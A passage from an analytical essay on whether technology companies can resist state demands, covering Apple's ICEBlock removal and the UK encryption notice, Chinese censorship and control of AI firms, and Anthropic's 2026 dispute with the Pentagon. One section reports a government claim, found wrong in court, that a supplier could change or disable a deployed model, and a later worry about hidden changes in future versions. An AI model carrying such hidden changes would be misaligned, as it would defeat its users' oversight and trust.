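Aaron's own suit, filed in Washington in December 2025, has moved more slowly. The government says he can't show that its officials, rather than Apple's judgement, caused the removal, and that nothing they said amounted to a threat. Aaron replies that Bondi publicly described the removal as compliance. He also says the threats of prosecution made him give up plans for an Android version, change his travel and switch to encrypted messages. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* listed no ruling on the government's motion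 to dismiss as of mid-November 2026.

Apple was in a far better position to bring such a case. It knew exactly what the officials had said, so it wouldn't have faced the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. It also had more money than all the developers and their lawyers combined. But it didn't have enough reason to fight for a free app made by somebody else. If officials phone privately and never mention the call on television, the developers may have no case at all.

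### Britain's secret notice

The British dispute is closer to the San Bernardino case, because the government again wanted access to customers' encrypted data. By default, Apple holds the keys to much of its customers' iCloud data, including phone backups, and can unlock that data when a court orders it to. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps those keys on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to.

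Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which can require the company to remain able to supply data in readable form. The company may not tell anyone that it has received one. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice covering users worldwide. Two weeks later Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain. It said that it had never built a back door and never would.

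Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple effectively complied. That seems right for British customers, who no longer have the setting that put their data out of reach. But if the newspaper's account of the notice was accurate, Apple withheld most of what the government wanted, because it weakened one product in one country and left it intact elsewhere. Apple could give up one feature in one market because it had many products and markets, whereas Ladar Levison had to close Lavabit to avoid exposing his customers.

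Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused and disclosed the parties and the power in dispute. Campaign groups had begun a parallel case in March, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

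American officials then sided with Apple, objecting to a British order that might expose Americans' data. In July the *Financial Times* quoted an official in Britain's technology department who said that the US vice-president was very annoyed and that the Home Office would have to back down. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Rozenshtein expects large companies to prevail in much this way, by setting one part of a government against another, though here the pressure came from a foreign government. The dispute also fits Eichensehr's triangle, with Apple and the US government opposing the British government.

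The alliance didn't protect British users for long. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time for British users' data. It also reported that Washington was no longer pressing London to withdraw the order; American officials had apparently got what they wanted for Americans.

The tribunal had dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026. The government still refused, on grounds of national security, to confirm or deny that any notice existed. In a judgment of 19 November 2026, the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that position and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. They remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*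 (Stanciuc, 2026). They haven't decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple and the government expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, more than two years after British customers lost the setting.

Secrecy weakened Apple's best method from 2016, which was appealing to the public. In 2016 Cook could publish Pym's order and argue against it. In the British case, Apple needed the British government's permission to discuss the matter with American politicians. According to Carmichael and colleagues, two members of Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president, the attorney general and their staffs, but had barred it from giving Congress further details. The public debate depended on leaks and on campaign groups that were free to talk because they had received no notice.

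After the ruling, the government raised a version of Rozenshtein's objection. A spokesperson told Martin that elected governments and independent judges, rather than company boards, should decide questions of public safety.

### What had changed

Trump's second term probably explains part of Apple's behaviour over ICEBlock, because Apple, like Fiat and Peru's channel owners, had other business that the government could help or harm. Apple assembles most of its iPhones in Asia. In May 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of at least 25 percent on any iPhone not made in the United States, and Apple put the cost of existing tariffs at about $800 million for the quarter that ended in June. In August Cook promised another $100 billion of American investment at a White House event, where he gave Trump a glass plaque on a gold base. Trump said at the same event that companies investing in the country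 would be exempt from a planned tariff on chips.

The Justice Department, which demanded ICEBlock's removal, was also suing Apple, having accused it in 2024 of illegally monopolising smartphones. Apple has fought that case hard. Law360's *DOJ Can't Get Rethink On Apple Peek Into Fed Phone-Buying* describes a ruling that lets Apple see how the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies choose their phones. So Apple's lawyers were willing to confront the department over something central to Apple's business.

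Nobody has shown that tariffs or the lawsuit caused the removal, and Apple faced similar pressure in 2016. The Justice Department had sued it for fixing e-book prices, and the Supreme Court rejected Apple's final appeal during the San Bernardino dispute. The stakes in that case were much lower, at $450 million. Apple was more exposed to the government by 2025, but that can't be the whole explanation.

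Apple's record with other governments suggests that its response depends on the type of demand. In October 2019, it removed HKmap.live, an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track police. Chinese state media had attacked the app, and Apple said people were using it to ambush officers. Two years later, on the first day of Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed a voting guide app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Apple has removed politically awkward apps under several governments, but it went to court over encryption in 2016 and 2025. Its business seems to explain the difference. Customers pay Apple partly for privacy, whereas ICEBlock brought in no revenue and removing it took no engineering.

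Rozenshtein wrote about surveillance, so Apple's removal of an app doesn't refute him, but it does show how little his theory covers. The incentives that make Apple protect its customers' data don't extend to everything those customers might want to read or install, so a state that wants to suppress speech can demand that Apple remove apps or content.

The effect is large because Apple's store is a chokepoint. In the United States, an iPhone owner can install ordinary apps only from the App Store, and more than half of American smartphones are iPhones. A government that wanted to suppress apps would normally have to get every developer to comply. Aaron held out against the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and two other senior officials, but that made no difference once Apple gave way. Having more developers like Aaron would not have helped, because they would all have depended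 on Apple's decision. Egypt's small internet providers similarly depended on the companies that carried their traffic abroad. Eyes Up lost only some of its audience because, unlike ICEBlock, it had a website and an Android version.

Chatbots reach phones through the same two stores. They also work in a browser, so a removal would probably hurt an AI company less than it hurt Aaron. Still, a rule that separated chips, clouds and models would not change the stores, and Google, which owns one, also makes a leading chatbot. Opening the iPhone to rival stores would do more than such a rule. The European Union has required this since 2024, but Apple still checks every app before a rival store can offer it. In 2025 it used that power to block a file-sharing app from one of those stores, citing government sanctions rules.

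## China's technology giants and its smaller AI companies

Apple could have gone to court over ICEBlock but chose not to. Chinese companies rarely have that choice, realistically. China is still worth studying because its government has had to control both a few enormous technology companies and many small ones.

### Ant Group and Alibaba

In the autumn of 2020, Ant Group looked like a company that a government would hesitate to fight. It ran Alipay, a payment app with more than a billion users. It was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would be the largest share sale in history, at a price that valued the company at over $300 billion. Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, was probably the best-known businessman in China. He had also founded the online retailer Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant.

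On 24 October Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that regulators were holding back innovation and that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops. Nine days later four agencies summoned him and two Ant executives. The same day, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan made jointly with a bank. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

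Regulators had good reasons to worry about Ant. It had arranged more than 2 trillion yuan of loans but kept only about 2 percent on its own books, so banks and other investors carried nearly all the risk. But the securities regulator knew this when it approved Ant's share sale, about two weeks before the exchange stopped it.

In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Alibaba accepted the fine and publicly thanked the government for its oversight. Two days later regulators announced that Ant would become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank and would loosen the ties between its payment app and its loans. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou later took 10 percent of Ant's consumer lending unit. Ma gave up control of Ant in January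 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent. That July Ant paid a 7.1 billion yuan fine, and a share buyback valued it at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

A European competition regulator might also have fined Alibaba, so the fine alone isn't strong evidence of capture. In 2021 Alibaba and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, each promised 100 billion yuan for "common prosperity", Xi's campaign against inequality. These pledges are stronger evidence, because no law or order required them.

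### Why money and fame gave so little protection

In January 2015 Alibaba won a dispute with the agency that policed commerce, which had published a report accusing the company of tolerating fake goods. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao criticised an official by name and announced a formal complaint. Within days the agency withdrew the report and explained that the document had no legal force. Rozenshtein's theory that large companies win by dividing a government seems to have held in China too, as long as the dispute was with one agency. By November 2020 four agencies were acting together, apparently with Xi's backing, and Ma had no other part of the state to turn to.

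Ant's money was also of little use because the company needed licences to handle payments and make loans, and approval to sell shares. A company can pay a large fine out of its profits, but losing a licence it needs to operate would end those profits. Vodafone's business in Egypt depended on a licence in the same way.

Popularity protects a company when officials have to answer to its customers, through elections, courts or a press that can take the company's side. Alipay's billion users had none of these. Ma's fame may even have made matters worse, because a businessman with a huge following who criticises the authorities can look like a political rival. He was not seen in public for almost three months after the speech.

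### One percent and a seat on the board

The government has also bought small stakes in units of the large platforms, through funds and companies linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. These stakes are known as golden shares because they carry far more power than stakes of that size normally would.

| Company | Date | Unit | Stake | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
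| Weibo, a site similar to Twitter | April 2020 | The unit that holds its main licences | 1% | One of three directors, with vetoes over some content decisions and future fundraising |
| ByteDance, TikTok's parent | April 2021 | The unit behind Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart | 1% | One of three directors |
| Alibaba | January 2023 | A media subsidiary in Guangzhou | 1% | A director |

The Weibo stake cost only about 10.7 million yuan, or $1.5 million. The other shareholders keep nearly all the profits, and the state gets a say inside the unit that decides what users can see. ByteDance has said that it needed the arrangement to obtain a news licence and that it doesn't affect TikTok outside China. There is little public evidence of how often the state's directors use their powers. They may seldom need to, because managers have a reason to consult a director first if they know he can block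 a decision.

Golden shares are practical partly because the platforms are large. Three small purchases gave the state board seats at companies that reach most Chinese internet users. Doing the same with every online forum and mobile game would take thousands of purchases, so the government controls smaller companies in another way.

### Making companies do the censoring

Chinese law holds companies responsible for what their users post. A company that fails to remove forbidden material can be fined or lose its licence, but the rules are vague about what is forbidden. Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) borrows the scholar Perry Link's image of an anaconda coiled in a chandelier, which rarely strikes but makes everyone below it careful.

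This is a suppression demand made to a very large number of firms. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, tested how well it worked. They opened accounts on 100 social media sites, 20 run by the government, 25 by state-owned companies and 55 by private companies. Their team wrote 1,200 different posts about current events, some supporting the government and some criticising it, assigned them to accounts at random, and tracked which ones survived.

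The sites' methods varied greatly. Sixty-six of the 100 automatically held back at least some posts for review, and 63 percent of the posts held back never appeared. Government sites used automatic review most and private sites least. King and colleagues think this is because an official who lets a dangerous post through can lose his job at once, whereas a private site wants to publish as much as it can to attract users.

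The results were much more uniform than the methods. Posts about protests and other collective action were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be removed than posts about other events. Whether a post praised or criticised the government made almost no difference. Human censors produced this pattern by reading posts one by one and correcting the mistakes of the automatic filters.

King and colleagues also set up their own social media site, closed to the public, so they could ask software suppliers how to censor it. The suppliers advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. On that basis, King and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, whose wages the state didn't have to pay. The suppliers also competed to sell better filters. In this market, having many firms gave the government cheaper and more inventive censorship.

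### Different lists from different companies

Other researchers extracted the lists of banned words hidden inside Chinese apps. In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2015) found 17,547 banned words and phrases on four video platforms, with limited overlap between companies. An earlier comparison of two chat programs found only 3 percent of 4,256 keywords on both lists. If the government had handed out a master list, the overlap would have been far greater.

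*Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games* (Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata, 2017) was a larger test, which compared 132 lists of censored keywords from 113 games. Games from the same city or of the same genre did not have more similar lists than other games. Games approved at around the same time had similar lists in this sample but not in a second sample of 129 games. Only a shared publisher or developer predicted similar lists in both samples, though the correlations were modest, between 0.15 and 0.23. Some companies had also banned the names of competing games.

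The video platforms' lists of banned words included a good deal of criticism of the government, which Knockel and Crete-Nishihata's team presents as evidence against King and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because a banned word stops a chat message automatically, without later review, whereas King and colleagues measured what was left on blogs and forums after human censors had finished. Even so, companies had clearly blocked some criticism that the theory of collective action predicts they would allow.

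The different lists show that control was less uniform, but not necessarily loose. The video companies covered many of the same topics with different words. Small companies could also be very cooperative. Tian Ge, which owned two of the video platforms, gave the local police the same access to its services as its own monitoring staff.

### When Weibo disobeyed

Some evidence of disobedience comes from Sina Weibo, one of the largest platforms. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, analysed leaked documents from the company and found that it had disobeyed 16 percent of the government's directives. Its main concern was that users would leave if it censored more strictly than Tencent, which ran a rival service. Miller also found that divisions within the Chinese state made disobedience easier.

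Leaked documents are difficult to check. A former employee gave the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press freedom group, Weibo's internal logs of censorship orders for each shift. When the group asked about the logs, Weibo's parent company answered that it didn't verify unofficial documents, according to the group's report *The business of censorship* (2016).

If ten companies each independently ignored 16 percent of directives, at least one would ignore any given directive about 83 percent of the time. Chinese censorship would then have failed constantly if it had needed every company to comply. It didn't need that, because the government mainly wants to keep protests from spreading, and a post that survives on one small forum for a day reaches few people. Companies also watched each other, so their decisions weren't independent. Weibo could be lax when Tencent was, but it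 didn't want to be the only company that let something through on a subject Xi cared about.

### Would fewer platforms censor more?

The economist Jessie Liu used some of the same keyword lists to study market structure directly. *Impact of Market Structure on Regulatory Compliance* (Liu 2021) followed three video platforms through 30 unexpected events, such as the 2015 chemical explosions in Tianjin. YY had about 6.4 million visitors a day, 9158 had about 168,000 and Sina Show had about 5,000. On average, YY banned more words related to each event and banned them sooner, while Sina Show tended to wait an extra week.

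In Liu's model, a platform that delays censorship risks a penalty that grows with the platform's size, but it also gains users who leave rivals that censor sooner. Suppose the largest of three platforms has 60 percent of all users, and a tenth of them leave when it censors, splitting evenly between the other two. A competitor that hasn't censored then gains 3 percent of the market. If the government closes the smallest platform, the one remaining competitor gains all 6 percent. Closing a disobedient platform can therefore give the others more reason to delay censorship.

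Having fewer platforms also means having bigger ones, which face heavier penalties, so the net effect on censorship could go either way. Liu estimated that closing Sina Show would reduce censorship across the market by 0.89 percent, and merging it with 9158 would reduce censorship by 0.91 percent. If users couldn't move between platforms, the same changes would increase censorship by 4.41 and 1.20 percent. Liu's shorter account of the research, *Why the Chinese Government Needs a Little Bit of Dissent* (ProMarket, 2020), suggests that this may be one reason Beijing tolerates a fragmented market. The politician in Trombetta and Rossignoli's model likewise leaves a few small outlets free because doing so makes the rest cheaper to silence.

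These effects are very small, and Liu measured how quickly platforms complied, not whether they refused. Liu treats 9158 and Sina Show as competitors because separate subsidiaries ran them with different word lists, but Tian Ge already owned both, so they may have competed less than the model assumes. The safest reading is that the number of platforms made little difference either way.

Jennifer Pan, one of King's co-authors, argued in 2017 that the nationality of the leading firms matters more. Chinese companies dominate social media in China, so the government can order them to delete individual posts. Where American platforms dominate, governments often have to block a whole site or try to drown out their critics. If Pan is right, ten domestic companies may be no harder to control than two, because the state has power over the licences, offices and staff of all of them.

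A foreign company can still have leverage if China needs it. Pan and Roberts, in *These 3 factors explain why the NBA and other companies struggle*, cite GitHub, an American site where programmers share code. China blocked it briefly in 2013 but let it back in because Chinese programmers wanted it and had no good domestic substitute. Being hard to replace protected GitHub, much as it protected each of Peru's channel owners.

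Microsoft is a wealthy foreign company that had gone to court against the US government over e-mails held in Ireland, yet its search engine, Bing, censored political searches in China more heavily than Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023) found more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms available in China. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results.

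### One test for every chatbot

China applies the same approach to chatbots but checks the results more closely. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should test their models on at least 500 questions that the models ought to refuse, and a model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. It also has to answer at least 95 percent of a separate set of 500 harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Developers write the questions themselves and keep their own lists of banned words. But a new developer has to pass before it can release a service to the public, so an additional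 service is unlikely to be one that resists state control.

### AI engineers who need permission to travel

DeepSeek, a small company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 for a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower cost. That March the technology news site The Information reported that some of its employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports.

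The limits have apparently grown since then. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the authorities had restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early that year. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that relayed the story, the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now need Beijing's permission to leave, even for short trips. These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other and with the government's published policy. The number of people affected is unknown.

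Part of that policy is now written into border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that the rules allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The Cyberspace Administration said that people with legitimate reasons to travel had nothing to fear. The reported travel limits go further than the border rules because they apply to engineers whom nobody has accused of breaking any rules.

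Alibaba designs chips, runs China's largest cloud business, trains the Qwen models and has hundreds of millions of customers, while DeepSeek does little except develop models. If Bloomberg is right, the state has still put the same restriction on both. It can do this without controlling a chip supplier or a cloud company, because the scarce resource is a fairly small number of engineers, most of whom live in China. Splitting Alibaba into separate companies would not make those engineers harder for the state to restrict.

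Gizmodo reported in September 2026, according to InternetUA, that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating the developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude.

### Manus moved to Singapore

Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, tried to get out of the state's reach. It started in China in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and in March 2025 it launched Manus, which browses the web and writes reports. It then raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company on 29 December for more than $2 billion.

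In April 2026 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, blocked Meta's purchase of Manus on national security grounds and ordered Meta to undo it. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told employees to stop using it, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again. It also said it would delete some users' data from the months under Meta "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The state newspaper China Daily called the outcome a rare reversal (*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

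This was a firm-specific demand, since only Meta could give Manus up. Beijing succeeded even though Meta is one of the world's richest companies and is based in California, and Manus was legally a Singapore company. The reasons aren't public, but Meta may have wanted to protect its advertising business. Although Facebook is blocked in China, Chinese companies that sell abroad bought about $18 billion of advertising from Meta in 2024. Manus's Chinese founders may also have had more to lose than Meta, and a $2 billion purchase was small enough for Meta to abandon without much harm.

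Beijing stopped an American company from owning Manus, but Manus remained in Singapore, and blocking a sale doesn't give the government a say in how the product works. The block may affect other founders more. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious Chinese AI specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving for good.

### What is missing without independent courts

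Chinese law allowed Alibaba to challenge its fine in court, and the regulator told the company it had six months to do so. But a lawsuit would have had little chance of success, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then the country's chief justice, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence. Suing would also have annoyed the officials who controlled Ant's licences.

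Google has fought European competition fines for years without anyone expecting it to lose its right to operate. In September 2024 a European court annulled a €1.49 billion fine against it. Google needed money to fight its case, as Apple did to challenge the order to unlock an iPhone, but the money was useful because a judge could rule against the government and the government would obey. Small litigants such as Nicholas Merrill depended on such judges even more.

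The argument that large firms protect the public therefore nearly requires independent courts. Most of the resources that defenders of giants list, such as lawyers, revenue and legal standing, help a firm use a court or last until it rules. Without independent courts, China's giants had little more power to refuse a united leadership than its small companies did. Fragmentation produced different lists of banned words and some slack where companies competed for users, but no firms that openly defied an order the leadership cared about.

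China's experience can't show which market structure would be harder to capture in the United States or Europe, because American and European companies can resist their governments in ways that Alibaba and DeepSeek can't. A Chinese company that complies may have had no alternative, so its compliance is weak evidence of what a company of the same size would do if it could sue. The comparison is more relevant when a company could sue but decides that its other business with the government is worth more, as Apple may have done over ICEBlock.

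## Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US government and then sued over the punishment that followed, which no Chinese developer could realistically have done. The company was rich, but it rented its computing power from firms that also sold to the US military. The dispute is the closest thing yet to a test of whether a developer that doesn't own the whole AI stack can hold out against a state. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

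### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic got Claude into classified systems before any rival, with help from its investor Amazon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*. Troops used Claude through Maven, an intelligence tool that involves the software company Palantir and runs on Amazon's cloud. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

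Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, came with looser terms than the public one. Agencies could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and even to conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could identify a target and launch a strike. Only the contract imposed these limits on the Pentagon. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

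In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, an objection that a better model might remove. He objected to surveillance because, he argued, lawmakers hadn't written existing law with AI in mind, so much of what AI makes possible is still legal.

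The negotiations apparently broke down over that kind of legal surveillance. Axios's *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* cites a source who said the Pentagon's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' locations, web browsing and financial records bought from brokers. If that is right, a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

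The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Officials said that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons have many grey areas, and that they couldn't debate each case with a supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told the court that in December Anthropic had proposed having officials call the company in real time when they wanted an exception. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked this to Anthropic's questions to Palantir about the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Still, a commander has good reason to avoid software whose maker might object during an operation.

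### The deadline and the two threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers and would never give any of them a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude its products from defence systems on security grounds. According to Axios, the government usually reserves this penalty for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions.

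The threats to compel Anthropic and to ban it are hard to justify together, because a company can't easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. They also implied different kinds of demand. Compelling Anthropic would make sense if only Claude could do the job (a firm-specific demand), while banning it would make sense if the Pentagon could use another company's model instead (a capability demand). Both conditions were partly true in February, because Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems but rivals were close to joining it.

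Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so no court had to decide whether it can make an AI company drop its terms of use. The threat shows a risk in being hard to replace. Peru's channel owners could charge a high price because they were irreplaceable, but a government that can legally compel supply has the most reason to do so when it can't do without the company.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. According to Axios, Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at that moment.

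The talks continued after that. On the morning of 4 March Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close". Hegseth had signed the formal designation the day before, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

### Threatening Anthropic's partners

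Hegseth's announcement also barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic and also supplied the military. If its partners had fully complied, Anthropic could have lost most of the data centres and chips it needed to train and run Claude. Egypt's government had threatened Vodafone in a similar way in 2011, through the network Vodafone leased from Telecom Egypt.

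Lawyers call this a secondary boycott because it punishes a company through those who deal with it. The formal notice was much narrower. Amodei said it covered Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of their military contracts (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Microsoft said that its lawyers had studied the rule and that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Google and Amazon also kept offering Claude for non-defence work.

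The government conceded more in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin that military contractors could use Claude for all their other work. They could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

The cloud companies had strong reasons to read the notice narrowly, because following Hegseth's announcement literally would have lost them a very large customer and damaged their own investments. Apple had no such reason to keep ICEBlock. A developer that depends on other companies is therefore safer if those companies would lose a lot by abandoning it. The law also helped, because the statute Hegseth cited did not allow him to order a boycott.

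Companies with less at stake moved away from Anthropic faster. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look for other models. It expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single supplier. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. Hegseth's post worked as jawboning, since it frightened some companies into doing more than any order required.

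Civilian agencies also acted within days. The Treasury announced it was ending all use of Claude, the Department of Homeland Security set up firewalls to block it, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

### The companies that took Claude's place

The Pentagon had two other developers ready for classified work by the night of 27 February, and a third was in talks.

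| Developer | Position at the end of February 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Cleared for classified systems that week | All lawful uses |
| OpenAI | Announced an agreement for classified networks on 27 February | All lawful uses, according to a State Department official; bans on mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, according to OpenAI |
| Google | In unclassified systems; the Pentagon was speeding up talks about classified ones | None yet for classified work |

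OpenAI's agreement is the most revealing because the two sides described it differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the contract included the company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. Jeremy Lewin, the State Department official, wrote that it allowed all lawful use and was a compromise that Anthropic had turned down. Both descriptions could be accurate if the contract defined the principles in terms of existing law, but the principles would then have added little protection against surveillance using data the government can lawfully buy. OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

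Hegseth's remark about having many other suppliers was therefore accurate, though the replacements were imperfect. Sources told Axios that xAI's Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like substitute for Claude, and one defence official expected removing Claude to be a "huge pain". But this was a capability demand, so one willing developer was enough.

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a petition asking their companies to take the same position as Anthropic, so that the Pentagon couldn't find a replacement. If every developer had done so, the Pentagon would have had no alternative supplier. But xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses, and its owner, Elon Musk, who attacked Anthropic publicly that Friday, wasn't likely to join the others.

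### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Congress passed one in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers government purchases of information technology more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review decisions under the 2018 law.

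| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Judge Lin, in California | The D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | The court ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September |

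On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire other developers, as long as it did so lawfully. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims but rejected its argument that the president had violated the separation of powers.

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic's contract terms had been in place for two years without raising security concerns, and the government had given the company a top-secret clearance during that time. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the disagreement became public. Three days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify it, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile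 manner through the press".

She also found that the memo's main technical claim was wrong. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or turn it off. To update the military's Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. By August the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

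Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it didn't really fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and other officials had since discussed working with the company on a new model. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott, and that the government should have told Anthropic about the accusations and let it respond before imposing such serious penalties.

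The ruling protects a company from retaliation, but it doesn't require anyone to buy its product. Lin said the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would have left a future government free to hire its more compliant competitors.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The second lawsuit went worse for Anthropic from the start. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic's wealth may have counted against it, since a company that can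 survive a penalty has a weaker case for suspending it. Prosecutors had used Apple's wealth against it in a similar way in 2016.

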